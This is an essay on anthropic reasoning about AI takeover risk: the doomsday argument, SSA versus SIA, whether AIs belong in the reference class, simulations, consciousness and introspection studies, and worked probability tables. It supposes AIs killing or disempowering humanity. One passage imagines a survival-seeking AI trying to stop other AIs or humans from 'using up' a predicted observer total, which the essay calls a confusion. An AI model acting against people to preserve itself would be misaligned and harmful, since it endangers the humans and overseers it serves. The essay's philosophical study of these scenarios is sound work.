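Bostrom's *FAQ* defends the doomsday argument from a believer's point of view, although he considers it inconclusive. It accepts that the argument would have misled early humans, but replies that any probabilistic rule fails for people in unusual positions. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not in the first 5%, 95% of them will be right, however long history lasts. *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity* adds that people in the past might not have found the forecasts strange, since Christians had predicted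 the apocalypse for the years 500, 801 and 1000. It concedes that this point is weak because of the lack of secular writers from the time.

The reply is less comforting when the later observers are AIs. In the commenter's universe with conscious AI, the rule has a very high success rate, but it succeeds only for machines, and the unlucky minority is the entire human species. Whether a human should care about that success rate is again the question of which reference class to use, so this reply cannot settle it.

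Lacki (2023), in *The Noonday argument*, objects that such reasoning leads to solipsism, the belief that one is the only conscious being. Suppose someone gives solipsism a probability ε of one in a billion. If the world really contains N people, where N is about 10^11, the chance of being this particular person is 1/N. On solipsism it is 1. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of solipsism becomes

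ε / [1/N + ε(1 − 1/N)],

which is about 99%. Counting observer-moments makes it worse, because it favours the idea that only the present moment of one's own experience exists, by a factor of at least about 10^17.

A defender might say that everybody is somebody in particular, so being oneself is not surprising. Lacki replies that every hand from a shuffled deck is equally unlikely, but drawing a royal flush on the first attempt is still strong evidence that someone rigged the deck, because a rigged deck makes that hand likely. A defender could also start with a much lower ε, but Lacki considers an absurdly small prior no better than the presumptuousness that critics find in SIA.

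His own solution is to describe the hypotheses in more detail. A lone mind could imagine itself to be the first human, the hundred billionth, or anyone else. If solipsism has to spread its probability over all these cases, it no longer predicts our exact experience any better than the ordinary view does.

Lacki concludes more generally that facts about which observer one is do not directly test physical theories. Applying this to AI undermines the commenter's example, because both universes contain the same 10^11 humans with the same memories, so finding oneself among those humans is not evidence for one universe over the other. But typicality then supports neither Pereira's conclusion nor the correction in the 99-AI row of the first table.

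### Simulated people

AIs that came after us might also create observers who believe they are us. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* that at least one of three things is true: humans are very likely to go extinct before reaching a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilizations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

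Machines that had taken over might also run such simulations, perhaps to study their origins. The people inside could remember the same 2026 that we do and find no AI catastrophe in their past, even though a takeover had already happened in the world running the simulation. Seeing no past catastrophe would then not guarantee that an observer lives in a world that avoided one.

We can extend the example of the 100 civilizations by assuming that each one AIs took over simulates a billion people like us. If the risk was 1%, 99 billion real people and one billion simulated people have clean records. If it was 50%, there are 50 billion of each. The total is 100 billion either way, so under SIA a clean record is no evidence about the risk, and the probability of the higher risk stays at 50%. If each civilization that AIs took over simulates ten billion people, the totals are 109 billion and 550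 billion, and that probability rises to 83%. If civilizations that avoided a takeover also simulate ten billion people each, it falls to about 49%.

The direction of the effect therefore depends on who runs more simulations of people like us, and nobody has evidence about that. The calculation concerns the risk in the world outside the simulation. The history inside a simulation may still be an accurate guide to events inside it, and its inhabitants could reasonably rely on that history for everything except who owns the computers running the simulation.

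Simulations would also let someone keep all three of the statements that seemed to conflict. If later AIs used most of their computing power to run human-level minds, we could be typical observers even if an AI explosion occurs. Pereira doubts this, arguing that a simulated world must either be simpler than the world containing the computer or run slower than real time, and that simulations inside simulations must be simpler or slower still. He concedes that a simulation could hold more minds than the world outside if it used little computing power on their surroundings, but he sees no reason to think we live in such a simulation.

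*Why doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments* argues that people sympathetic to doomsday reasoning have particular reason to resist Bostrom's conclusion. Its case that we are probably not simulated is meant to avoid assuming that we are equally likely to be any mind that resembles ours.

### An AI that applies the argument to itself

An AI system could work out its own place among observers, and could believe the doomsday argument even if the argument is unsound. Suppose a billion AI observers have existed so far and the total doubles every year. The simplest version of the argument, due to the physicist Richard Gott, gives a 50% chance that one is in the later half of one's class and a 95% chance that one is not in the first 5%. (*The Doomsday Argument* rejects this version because it ignores all other evidence about the future.)

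An AI that counted only AIs as observers would see a 50% chance that there will never be more than two billion of them, a total they would reach in one year. It would be 95% confident that there will never be more than 20 billion, which they would reach in a little over four years. If it also counted humans, it would start from about 110 billion observers, and the same reasoning would put the 50% limit nearly seven years away and the 95% limit eleven years away. The first superintelligent system, if it counted only its own kind, would be 95% confident that there will never be more than 20 such systems.

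These forecasts don't have to mean destruction. Growth might stop because people shut the systems down, because progress stalled, or because a few long-lived systems replaced many others. But if the AI counted observer-moments, long-lived systems would also use up the predicted total. An AI that used SIA would have no extra reason to expect an early end.

Bostrom insists that the existence of distant observers affects only what one should believe and has no influence on physical chances here. An AI that wanted to survive would therefore be mistaking evidence for a cause if it assumed that only a fixed number of observers remained and tried to stop other AIs, or humans, from using up that number. Destroying other minds would remove a danger only if those minds were dangerous. A reader of Bostrom's *FAQ* pointed out a similar absurdity, that people could beat the argument by shooting 90% of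 the population so that society would last ten times longer.

Humans and AIs with the same evidence would also disagree if each counted only its own kind. In the earlier example, an engineer who counts only humans favours the AI explosion by 1,000 to 1. An AI system in the same office that counts only AIs favours the stall by a million to 1, because there would be 200 billion AIs in all with a stall and 200 quadrillion with an explosion.

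*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* describes a smaller case of this kind. Beauty wakes on Monday, and again on Tuesday only if a fair coin lands tails. A prince in the same room wakes on both days however the coin lands, and neither can remember an earlier waking. When the prince wakes and sees that Beauty is awake, he should give heads a probability of 1/3. If Beauty counts only her own wakings under SSA, she gives it 1/2, although she knows everything he knows and agrees that his reasoning is right for him. The paper argues that this proves her reference class is too narrow. If the engineer and the AI system put humans and AIs into one class, they would both favour the stall by about 1,000 to 1, and under SIA neither would change their odds.

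## The case for leaving AI minds out

If AI systems do not belong in the reference class, a takeover that killed every human would leave nobody in the class to observe it, even if the machines kept running. Someone who uses SSA then stays at 50% in the example of the 100 civilizations and also has to accept Katja Grace's result that an AI explosion looks more likely.

The reasons for leaving AIs out concern identity, consciousness and evidence, and each excludes a different set of machines.

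### Whether a human could have been an AI

In August 1998 Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a mailing list about minds that might succeed ours. Hanson contrasted biological intelligences, which live for decades at most, with "postbio" ones that might live for thousands or billions of years. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"*, replied that if both kinds belong to one class, as tall and short people do, then finding oneself biological suggests that postbiological minds will not vastly outnumber us. But he said it was "not clear" that they do, and he suspected there might be a loophole in this reasoning if postbiological minds are fundamentally different from biological ones.

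Later that month, in *Re: Doomsday Closing Argument* (1998), Bostrom rejected Hanson's proposal to include things that observe nothing. He argued that if you had been as likely to be a grain of sand as an observer, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that you are an observer. He also objected that it is unclear which lumps of matter to count, since a human body contains bacteria and both consist of particles. He called the question of whom to include, for example whether to include posthumans, "perhaps the biggest remaining philosophical problem in anthropic reasoning".

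The sand argument gives only limited support for excluding AIs from the reference class. It works because we know that sand exists in enormous quantities and that we are not sand. If conscious-seeming machines already outnumbered people by a billion to one, our surprise at being human would likewise be a reason to exclude them. But the machine populations that might follow a takeover are hypothetical, so someone surprised to be human can keep AIs in the class and conclude that those populations are less likely to exist, as Pereira does.

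A more direct argument is that a human could not have been an AI, so the survival of AIs would not make a takeover observable to that human. Taken literally, this argument would also rule out my having been any other human. I could not have been my neighbour, who has different parents and a different body, so the class of people I could have been would contain only me. Bostrom's prisoners only need to be ignorant of which cell they are in, and do not have to suppose that they might have been born as someone else.

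So the useful question is whether, for all I know, I might be one of these machines, and sometimes I might. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, imagine that you know a computer will copy your brain state into a simulation tonight. When you wake, they argue, you should think you are as likely to be the simulation as the original. If there are 100 simulations, the odds are 100 to 1 that you are one of them.

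No human could mistake themselves for an AI system that knows it is an AI. If that is a reason to exclude such systems, it is also a reason to exclude most of the humans who have ever lived, since no one alive today could mistake themselves for a medieval farmer, for example. The doomsday argument, however, does count medieval farmers.

### Three tests of an observer

People who require consciousness need not say what an observer can do. Two other tests ignore experience and look only at abilities.

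One question is whether a system can ask which observer it is. Bostrom illustrated this kind of knowledge with two people who have lost their memories and are wandering on different floors of a library. One finds a map marked "You are here" and learns something new, even if he already knew every fact about the library and that two such people were in it. Burock replaces them with two robots. The robot that finds the map links "you" to its model of itself, updates the variable that holds its location, and walks out. It does this without any conscious experience, and Burock thinks every puzzle about observers would have the same answers if the observer were a language model.

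Burock argues that either human observers have some special property, which defenders of anthropic reasoning must explain, or the class of observers expands to include simple AIs, car navigation systems and most living things. He concludes that no such class exists. One could avoid this conclusion by requiring that an observer be able to compare hypotheses about its own position, which a car navigation system cannot do. Burock objects that such requirements rely on vague terms like "reasoning", but vagueness about borderline cases would not make the clear cases doubtful.

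Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the other test, which is whether a species can collect and analyse data on its own survival, for instance by dating fossils. Fewer humans pass this test than either of the other two, since nobody could date fossils reliably until recently, but machines might pass it easily.

| Being | Conscious? | Can ask which observer it is? | Can study its record of survival? |
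|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn baby | Yes | No | No |
| Human 100,000 years ago | Yes | Probably | No |
| Car navigation system | Almost certainly not | Only in Burock's minimal sense | No |
| Advanced AI system in 2026 | Disputed | Yes | Yes, if it has the data |
| Machines that outlived humanity | Unknown | Very probably | Probably, if records survived |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that a machine must correct for selection if its ability to make an estimate is correlated with the quantity it is estimating. Machines that would exist only after a takeover would all find one in their past, however rare takeovers are. Their record would therefore be as uninformative as the human record is said to be, though it would always show a takeover where the human record shows none. A machine that would have existed with or without a takeover would not have this problem.

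The definition also refers to a species' *own* record. Machines that studied the end of humanity would be studying another group's extinction, as palaeontologists do with dinosaurs, and their own record would have no gap in it. Someone could therefore accept that these machines are observers but deny that they belong in a class defined by the human record. But a human historian on Mars who studied an extinction on Earth would be in the same position, and few people would leave the historian out of the class.

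### Whether AI systems are conscious

There is no agreed test of consciousness, so researchers look for features that theories of consciousness treat as important. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the best-known attempt, by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues. In 2023 they derived 14 indicators from five families of theories. They concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one with the indicators.

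One of those theories, global workspace theory, holds that specialized parts of the brain compete for a workspace with limited capacity, which then broadcasts its contents back to all of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes recent work by Gurnee and colleagues suggesting that language models have something similar, a small subspace of their internal activity that acts as a bottleneck. If this is right, language models may partly have at least one feature that sceptics could once say they lacked. That would matter a great deal to someone who accepts global workspace theory, but hardly at all to someone who thinks consciousness requires living cells.

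*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) tries to combine such views. The model has 13 "stances" on consciousness and 206 indicators. Experts judge how likely a system is to have each indicator. The model uses these judgments to update the probability of consciousness on each stance, then averages the results, giving more weight to stances that experts find more plausible. The evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and much less strongly than against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple early chatbot. On some stances, the evidence favoured consciousness in the 2024 models. The same method strongly supported consciousness in chickens. Shiller and colleagues urge caution about the exact probabilities, and AI systems have advanced a great deal since 2024.

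All these assessments apply indicators from humans to machines, which requires further assumptions. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) gives a simple example. Scalp electrodes record voltages in microvolts, but a language model's internal state is a list of numbers in arbitrary units, and there is no direct conversion between them. Researchers also have no machines known to be conscious on which to check an indicator, which weakens a negative result as much as a positive one.

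Schwitzgebel and Pober give a reason for doubt that does not depend on any theory of consciousness. A person who says "hello" normally intends to greet someone. A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on makes the same sound, but only because its designers expected children to recognize it as a greeting. The toy is a mimic, meaning that its behaviour is best explained by how an audience reacts to a resemblance. The behaviour is therefore not evidence that the toy intends to greet anyone.

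They argue that language models are mimics in the same sense. Early training rewards a model for matching human text, and developers do this for readers who will take the output as meaningful. If the texts had been different, the model's answers would be too, even if the world were the same. A model's statement that it is afraid is therefore not the evidence of fear that a person's would be.

Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that mimics may be conscious. A butterfly that copies the colours of a toxic species may happen to be toxic too, and developing states like people's might be the easiest way for a model to imitate them. Schwitzgebel and Pober also accept that later training, which can reward correct answers and successful actions, makes a system less purely a mimic. Their argument would not apply to systems that learned mainly by dealing with the world directly. That could include machines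 long after a takeover, since an AI that had killed the humans would no longer be under pressure to please them.

One of their replies to a technical problem would exclude mimics from the group with which humans compare themselves. Here, it would exclude today's language models without settling whether those models are conscious. But they designed that group for a different question, whether aliens that behave like us would be conscious. They define an observer by behaviour there because defining observers as conscious would exclude any unconscious aliens in advance.

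Someone using SSA who is unsure whether AIs are conscious cannot simply average the answers for the two cases, because under SSA being human is also evidence about whether AIs are conscious. Suppose this person thinks AIs are equally likely to be conscious or not, and that only conscious beings count. Suppose also that the 100 civilizations again have 99 AIs for each human killed. The human's answer would be 50% if AIs are not conscious and 2% if they are. The average of 26% does not account for the evidence from being human.

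There are four combinations of risk and consciousness, all equally likely at first. If AIs are not conscious, every observer is human on either risk. If they are, half of all observers are human when the risk is 1%, and only 1% are human when it is 50%. The probability of the higher risk is therefore

(1 + 0.01) / (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.01),

or about 40%. The probability that AIs are conscious also falls, from 50% to 20%, although the person has not examined a single AI. People who find that second result unacceptable have a reason to doubt SSA, but not a reason to think that AIs are unconscious.

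### What AI systems know about themselves

A system that only repeats human sentences about itself might output "I wonder which copy I am" without having any information about its own state. Researchers have tested whether models have such information by altering the models' internal activity and asking the models whether they detect a change.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 that they might inject a "thought" into its activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs. They added a pattern associated with a concept on some trials and nothing on others. The model sometimes reported an injection and named the concept correctly. In one case it identified a pattern for text in capital letters before it had written anything that could have revealed the pattern. The paper warns that other details in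 the model's reports may be invented.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. A model that was only guessing would also report injections in trials that had none. The failures may partly reflect training, since the paper cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%. When tested on concepts that were not in that training, their models named the right one 71.2% of the time, and they gave no false alarms.

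Prompting can also reveal abilities that a model doesn't normally show. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default the model denied that anything had happened, although its internal activity contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts had been injected, rising from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would require about 3.2 bits, so the model could partly identify the concepts but was often wrong.

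*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) finds that two large open-source models can detect that something unusual has happened without being able to identify what. Both models' most common wrong guess was "apple". The paper argues that their correct guesses occurred because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to talk about it. These findings seem to conflict with the Qwen result, though the models and methods differed. The paper also compares its findings to Nisbett and Wilson's well-known account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

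These experiments show that some models' statements about themselves depend on what is happening inside them, which mimicry alone would not predict. They do not show that the models feel anything. A model could fail every injection test and still pass the second test of an observer, because to work out its place among observers it needs to know how many copies or rivals might exist and what it would see in each case. It can learn this from documents, as people do.

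### Only observers with evidence like mine

The last reason for exclusion applies whatever AIs are like, conscious or not. A machine that remembers killing humanity has very different evidence from a human in 2026 who has seen no AI catastrophe. If the reference class contains only observers who could not tell themselves apart from that human, the machine is outside it.

Schneider and Olum regard the observers who share my experiences and memories as the smallest class anyone could use. I might be any of these observers, so I cannot leave any of them out. The class would exclude nearly all AIs but include simulations of people like us.

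Bostrom rejected such a class as generally too small. He imagined two equally plausible theories about three men in separate rooms. On the first, two have black beards and one has a white beard, and on the second, the numbers are reversed. A man who finds he has a black beard should favour the first theory by 2 to 1. But if his class contains only men with his evidence, everybody in it has a black beard on both theories, so his beard gives him no reason to favour either.

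The clean record is like the black beard. If there are many civilizations, some people will have a clean record at either level of risk, and limiting the reference class to those people makes the record uninformative. The comparison is exact if one AI replaces each dead human, because the total number of observers is then fixed, as in the three rooms. If nobody replaces the dead, the total varies, and we can't use the beard example to decide what to conclude.

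Bostrom later held that a scientifically respectable argument should give nearly the same answer for any reasonable reference class. Our confidence that ordinary measurements are not freak errors meets this standard, because many different classes support it. The doomsday argument fails it, because it only works if minds of the distant future, perhaps running on quite different hardware, are in the same class as ours. By the same standard, an SSA calculation that gives 50% when the class excludes AIs and 2% when it includes them should not persuade anyone who has not already chosen a class. Bostrom thought some subjective choice would always remain, much as reasonable people can start with different probabilities.

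The statistician Radford Neal rejects this comparison in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He argues that a person's starting probabilities express beliefs about the world, but a choice of reference class does not. In his example, someone expects at most 10^12 humans ever to live and wonders whether there are 10^16 intelligent beings on Jupiter. Under SSA, being human divides the odds that these beings exist by 10,000, but only if they are intelligent enough to belong to the reference class. The odds therefore depend on where one draws that line, even though nobody has looked at Jupiter.

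### Reasoning without a class

Neal proposes using all of one's evidence and no reference class. Under his method, full non-indexical conditioning, a person asks how probable each hypothesis makes it that *somebody* exists with exactly their memories, down to details like the name of a kindergarten teacher. "Non-indexical" means that the method uses facts about what the universe contains but ignores the further fact that one of the people in it is me.

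He illustrates it with an experiment that is equally likely to have any number of subjects from 1 to 20. Each subject flips a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you considered only that somebody got this sequence, you would put the probability that there are 20 subjects at 6.9% and the probability that there is only one at 0.9%. But you also know that a subject with all your other memories got it. Each extra subject adds another small chance that such a person takes part, so 20 subjects are exactly 20 times as probable as one, at 9.5% against 0.5%.

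The same reasoning applies to the 100 civilizations. Let ε be the tiny probability that a given person in a surviving civilization has exactly my memories. If the risk was 1%, surviving civilizations contain 99 billion people, and the probability that somebody has my memories is about 99 billion × ε. If the risk was 50%, it is about 50 billion × ε. The ε cancels, and belief in the higher risk falls from 50% to 50/149, or about 34%.

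This calculation leaves out AIs because none of them has my memories, unless somebody is simulating me. Even so, survival is evidence of safety. Their different evidence is therefore a good reason to ignore AIs, but it does not show that a record without catastrophe is uninformative. That conclusion also required assuming that somebody with my evidence would exist whatever the risk.

Neal also shows why using SSA and SIA together gives the same result. Let C be the number of observers in the class if some hypothesis is true, and D the number of those observers who have my evidence. SIA multiplies the hypothesis's prior probability by C, and SSA multiplies it by D/C. C cancels, leaving the prior multiplied by D, so it makes no difference whether the class includes AIs, provided that it includes everyone who might have my evidence.

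One drawback of Neal's method is that it favours theories with more observers, as SIA does. Neal thinks this is reasonable when two theories differ only in how densely observers fill a universe of the same size. He draws no clear conclusion when the theories imply universes of different sizes.

The method also works only if the universe is small enough that nobody else is likely to have my exact memories. Neal estimates that the number of possible sets of human memories is about 30 billion digits long, while there would be only about 10^42 observers even if every star in the observable universe had a planet with life. But the universe may be infinite. In that case, the probability that somebody has my memories is 1 whether the risk is 1% or 50%, so belief in the higher risk stays at 50%. Tomasik therefore concludes in *Anthropics without Reference Classes* that the method works well in small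 finite cases but runs into trouble in a large enough multiverse. Neal replies that an infinite universe would also upset ordinary ideas about decisions and ethics, so it is a poor test of rules of reasoning.

### Counting copies

Anyone who includes AIs as observers must decide how to count them. A company can run one model in a million conversations at once, and after a takeover the same model might run billions of times, so it could count as one observer or as billions.

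Schneider and Olum reject counting identical simulations as a single observer. They imagine ten groups of 100 simulated people, identical within each group, with each group betting on a different horse in a ten-horse race. Under that rule, there are ten observers before the race, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of winning. Afterwards the program makes a tiny change to each of the 100 winners, too small for them to notice, so they are no longer identical. There are now 100 winning observers and nine losing ones, and everyone should be about 92% confident of having won. Since a trivial change to a program shouldn't have this effect, they prefer to count duplicates separately.

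That choice leads to trouble too. Some computers carry out every step twice for reliability, and a mind on such a machine would count as two observers because of an engineer's decision. Schneider and Olum go on to consider a second computer that only copies each state of the first, and then a magnetic tape that stores the states without running anything. They find no clear point at which to stop counting, and they consider this a serious problem for anthropic reasoning in general. (They also note that the human brain is highly redundant, so each of us might count many times.)

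Burock takes the opposite view. He argues that a thousand indistinguishable observers should have the weight of one, because a thousand indistinguishable marbles do not give a thousand different outcomes. But this would not reduce a widely used AI model to one observer, since two conversations with the same model diverge as soon as their users type different things. Only runs with exactly the same inputs and outputs would be indistinguishable throughout.

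Trotta and Starkman, in *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?*, ask whether a whole civilization might be one collective observer, since its members pass on what they learn. Neal suggests treating the intellectual community as a unit for similar reasons. He notes that this reverses the doomsday argument, because there were many separate communities in the past, while a civilization that spread through the galaxy would probably stay in contact and count as one. AI instances that pooled their memories would be a better example of a collective observer than any human society.

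Trotta and Starkman show how much such choices can matter in a calculation about dark energy, the energy of empty space. Such calculations usually weight possible universes by their number of galaxies, which makes the amount of dark energy we measure unsurprising. Trotta and Starkman instead weighted them by the number of observations that could ever take place in them. Assuming observers arise when the universe is as old as ours is now, this weighting put the chance of measuring at least as much dark energy as we do at about 9 in a million. They found no principled reason to prefer either weighting.

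The effect on the AI example is just as large. Suppose each takeover replaces a civilization of a billion people with 99 billion instances of one model. If each instance is an observer, a human using SSA lowers the probability of the 50%-risk hypothesis to 2%. If all the instances are a single observer, nearly every observer is human under either hypothesis, and the probability stays at 50%. Counting all the copies as one observer therefore gives the same answer as leaving AIs out, even if nobody doubts that AIs are conscious.

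Neal's method lets a human avoid this choice, because the number of AI copies doesn't affect whether a human with particular memories exists. It would not help the AIs themselves. Neal assumed that exact duplicates are so improbable that one would have to search an unimaginably large universe to find them, but an AI system may have thousands in the same building. The probability that somebody with its memories existed would be close to 1 whether there were ten copies or ten million, so its own existence would give it no evidence about how many there were.

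## How the answer changes with the rule and the survivors

An example can show how much of the disagreement comes from the rule of reasoning and how much from who would remain. Let h be the chance that an AI catastrophe would have happened by now, and suppose someone thinks h is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. For each person alive in a safe world, meaning one without a catastrophe, a world that had the catastrophe contains s humans and m AI observers. If s and m are both 0, nobody remains. If s is 1, everyone survives but is disempowered. If s is 0 and m is 100, all humans are dead and there are 100 AI observers for each person in a safe world.

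The person reasoning is a human who finds no catastrophe in the past, and survivors of a catastrophe would know it had happened. The results below are calculated from numbers invented to compare the rules, and are not published estimates of the risk.

### Rules on which survivors make no difference

Ordinary updating, which Thomas defends, uses only the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. That probability is 1 − h, which is 0.1 for the high risk and 0.9 for the low one. Belief in the high risk therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.10. The calculation doesn't include s or m because both describe worlds that the evidence has ruled out.

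SIA gives the same answer less directly. The calculation here counts only observers alive now. If a catastrophe would leave nobody, the high risk implies a ninth as many observers as the low risk, so SIA puts belief in the high risk at 0.10 before the person looks at the record. The record doesn't change that belief, because everyone alive has a clean one. If everybody would survive a catastrophe, both hypotheses imply the same number of observers, so belief starts at 0.50. The clean record is nine times as likely on the low risk, which lowers belief in the high risk to 0.10. Jessica Taylor's Cold War example, from a post subtitled *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, works the same way.

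SSA also gives 0.10 if there is only one Earth. Once the evidence has ruled out a catastrophe, the one remaining history has the same number of people under either value of h, so being one of them favours neither value.

This result doesn't account for future observers. In the online discussion of Thomas's paper, Trammell gave an example that includes them. A world lasts one to three years, with one observer per year, and the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. Someone in the second year should give the higher risk a probability of about 0.36 under SIA and 0.40 under SSA. The answers differ because an observer in the third year is less likely to exist if the risk is high, and SSA favours hypotheses on which fewer other observers exist. When Trammell removed the third year, both rules gave 0.36. The disagreement was therefore a small-scale version of the doomsday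 argument, not a disagreement about how to interpret survival up to the second year.

### Taking existence for granted

A person who treats the existence of observers as given can reach a very different answer. With 100 possible worlds for each value of h, 10 of the high-risk worlds and 90 of the low-risk worlds are safe. If a catastrophe leaves nobody, the other 100 worlds contain no observers.

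One way to condition on existence is to discard all the empty worlds together. That leaves 100 safe worlds, 10 of which have the high risk, so belief in the high risk falls to 0.10. Taylor applies SSA to a single planet this way. Another way is to discard the empty worlds within each group separately and then give the two groups equal weight again. Every remaining world in both groups is safe, so belief stays at 0.50. Only the second method produces an anthropic shadow, because it stops the number of empty worlds from counting against the high risk.

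If a catastrophe would leave even one observer, no world is empty and there is nothing to discard. Both methods then give 0.10. A single human in captivity would be enough to move the answer from 0.50 to 0.10, and so would one AI system if it belonged to the reference class. The jump is smaller for someone who is unsure whether anyone would remain. Let Q be the chance that somebody does. The likelihood of a clean record, given that somebody exists, is

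(1 − h) / (1 − h + hQ).

If the chance that some humans survive a takeover is 0.75, as Ryan Greenblatt estimates, belief in the high risk is 0.12. If that chance is only 0.1, belief in the high risk is 0.35.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues condition only on our species having become able to study its own record. People could already do this in 1990, before any AI system could have killed everyone. To get 0.50 for AI, one has to condition on somebody being able to study the record *now*.

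### Many Earths with the same hazard

Now suppose there are a great many planets like Earth, and h is the same on all of them. The person still does not know whether h is 0.9 or 0.1. Under SSA, the answer depends on the share of all observers in the reference class who are humans alive now in safe worlds.

Let a be the number of past observers in the class for each person alive now. These people lived before the danger, so their number does not depend on h. On an average planet there are then a past observers, 1 − h people in safe worlds and h(s + m) observers who remain after a catastrophe. The likelihood of the evidence is

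(1 − h) / [a + (1 − h) + h(s + m)].

If half of humanity survives the catastrophe, there are no AI observers, and the reference class is limited to the present, then s is 0.5 and both m and a are 0. The likelihood is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45) = 0.182 for the high risk and 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05) = 0.947 for the low risk. Belief in the high risk becomes 0.182 / (0.182 + 0.947), or 0.16.

Suppose there are machines and a wider class, with m = 100, s = 0 and a = 13, which is roughly the number of dead humans for each living one. The likelihood is 0.1 / (13 + 0.1 + 90) = 0.00097 under the high risk and 0.9 / (13 + 0.9 + 10) = 0.0377 under the low risk. Belief in the high risk becomes 0.00097 / (0.00097 + 0.0377) = 0.025.

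The table gives the degree of belief in the high risk under each rule, counting AIs as observers. If AIs don't count as observers, the last column would match the first.

| Rule | Nobody remains | Half of humans remain | All humans remain | 100 AIs for each human killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| SIA | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| SSA, one Earth, no future observers | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
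| Conditioning on somebody existing now | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| SSA, many Earths, present observers only | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| SSA, many Earths, past observers included | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

In the fifth row, the person learns nothing if nobody remains, because every present observer lives in a safe world whether the risk is high or low. If half of humanity remains, 18% of present observers live in safe worlds when the risk is high and 95% when it is low, so a clean record is good evidence that the risk is low. If everyone remains, the number of observers is fixed and the share in safe worlds is 1 − h, as in ordinary updating.

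As in the example of the 100 civilizations, the machines lower the answer below 0.10 by adding many observers to the reference class. With the high risk, only about 1 present observer in 900 is a human in a safe world, compared with about 1 in 12 with the low risk. Adding more machines makes little further difference, because belief in the high risk cannot fall below 1 in 82, or about 0.012, however large m becomes.

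Including past humans in the class brings the first column almost back to the ordinary answer. Whatever h is, there are 13 past humans for each living person, so the number of present observers hardly affects the total. Past humans also dilute the effect of the machines, but much less, because 13 past humans are few compared with the 90 machines that the high risk implies.

Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would kill half of humanity on average corresponds to the second column. With John Clark Levin's figure of 89% killed, the fifth row would give 0.34 and the sixth 0.10. Their disagreement about fatalities therefore matters a good deal if one counts only present observers on many Earths, but hardly at all under the table's other approaches.

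### One Earth or many

The number of planets matters because a catastrophe can empty one planet while people remain on another. Suppose that only present observers count and that a catastrophe leaves nobody on its planet. Under SSA, the only evidence is then that at least one planet still has people on it. With one planet, the chance of this is 0.1 if the risk is high and 0.9 if it is low. With two planets, the chances are 0.19 and 0.99, and belief in the high risk is 0.16. With ten planets that belief is 0.39, and with fifty it is 0.50 to two decimal places, because at least one planet is then almost certain to be inhabited whether the risk is high or low.

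The planets must also share the same unknown hazard. Suppose instead that there are 2,000 planets, half with a risk of 0.9 and half with a risk of 0.1, and that nobody knows which kind they live on. About 100 of the high-risk planets and 900 of the low-risk ones are safe. A person on a safe planet should put the probability of living on a high-risk one at 0.10, whether the other planets are empty or full of prisoners or machines. Lukas Finnveden made this point in the discussion of Thomas's paper, noting that mixing the two kinds of planet removes the difference between SSA and SIA.

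*How to Select Observers* (Garisto, 2020) uses the example of a full prison to explain why the two cases differ. The prison has two cellblocks, one with two cells and one with six. A prisoner who does not know which block he is in reads the number 2 on his door. Each block has one cell with that number, so he should give each block a probability of 1/2. Suppose instead that a warden picks a block and then a prisoner from it, both at random, and the prisoner is in a cell numbered 2. The chance of picking that cell was 1/2 if the warden chose the small block and 1/6 if he chose the large one, so the probability that he chose the small block is 3/4.

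Both blocks contain prisoners throughout, but the cases differ because the warden's choice excluded one block before anybody was selected. Garisto argues more generally that the selection effects in this debate tend to arise when the hypothetical worlds exclude one another and disappear when all of them exist. Mixed planets are like the prisoner's case because both levels of risk exist somewhere, whereas a shared hazard is like the warden's case because h has the same value everywhere.

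Garisto's argument also casts doubt on one of the rows that give 0.10. He thinks SIA is wrong where hypotheses exclude one another, because it weights them by population even though only one population exists. Someone who agrees cannot use SIA to avoid the effects of a shared hazard. A defender of SIA, commenting on Taylor's post, found it odd that the answer should depend on whether an experiment happens once or many times. If both universes exist, we can easily count how many people with given evidence are right, and the commenter would give the same answer if only one existed.

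Whether AI risk is a shared hazard is partly a technical question. If advanced AI systems tend to seek power for reasons that apply to any mind trained to pursue goals, the danger may be similar wherever a civilization builds them. If the danger depends mostly on competition between companies, the quality of government or which method researchers happen to find first, it probably varies widely from planet to planet. The more it varies, the closer the answer is to 0.10 and the less the survivors affect it.

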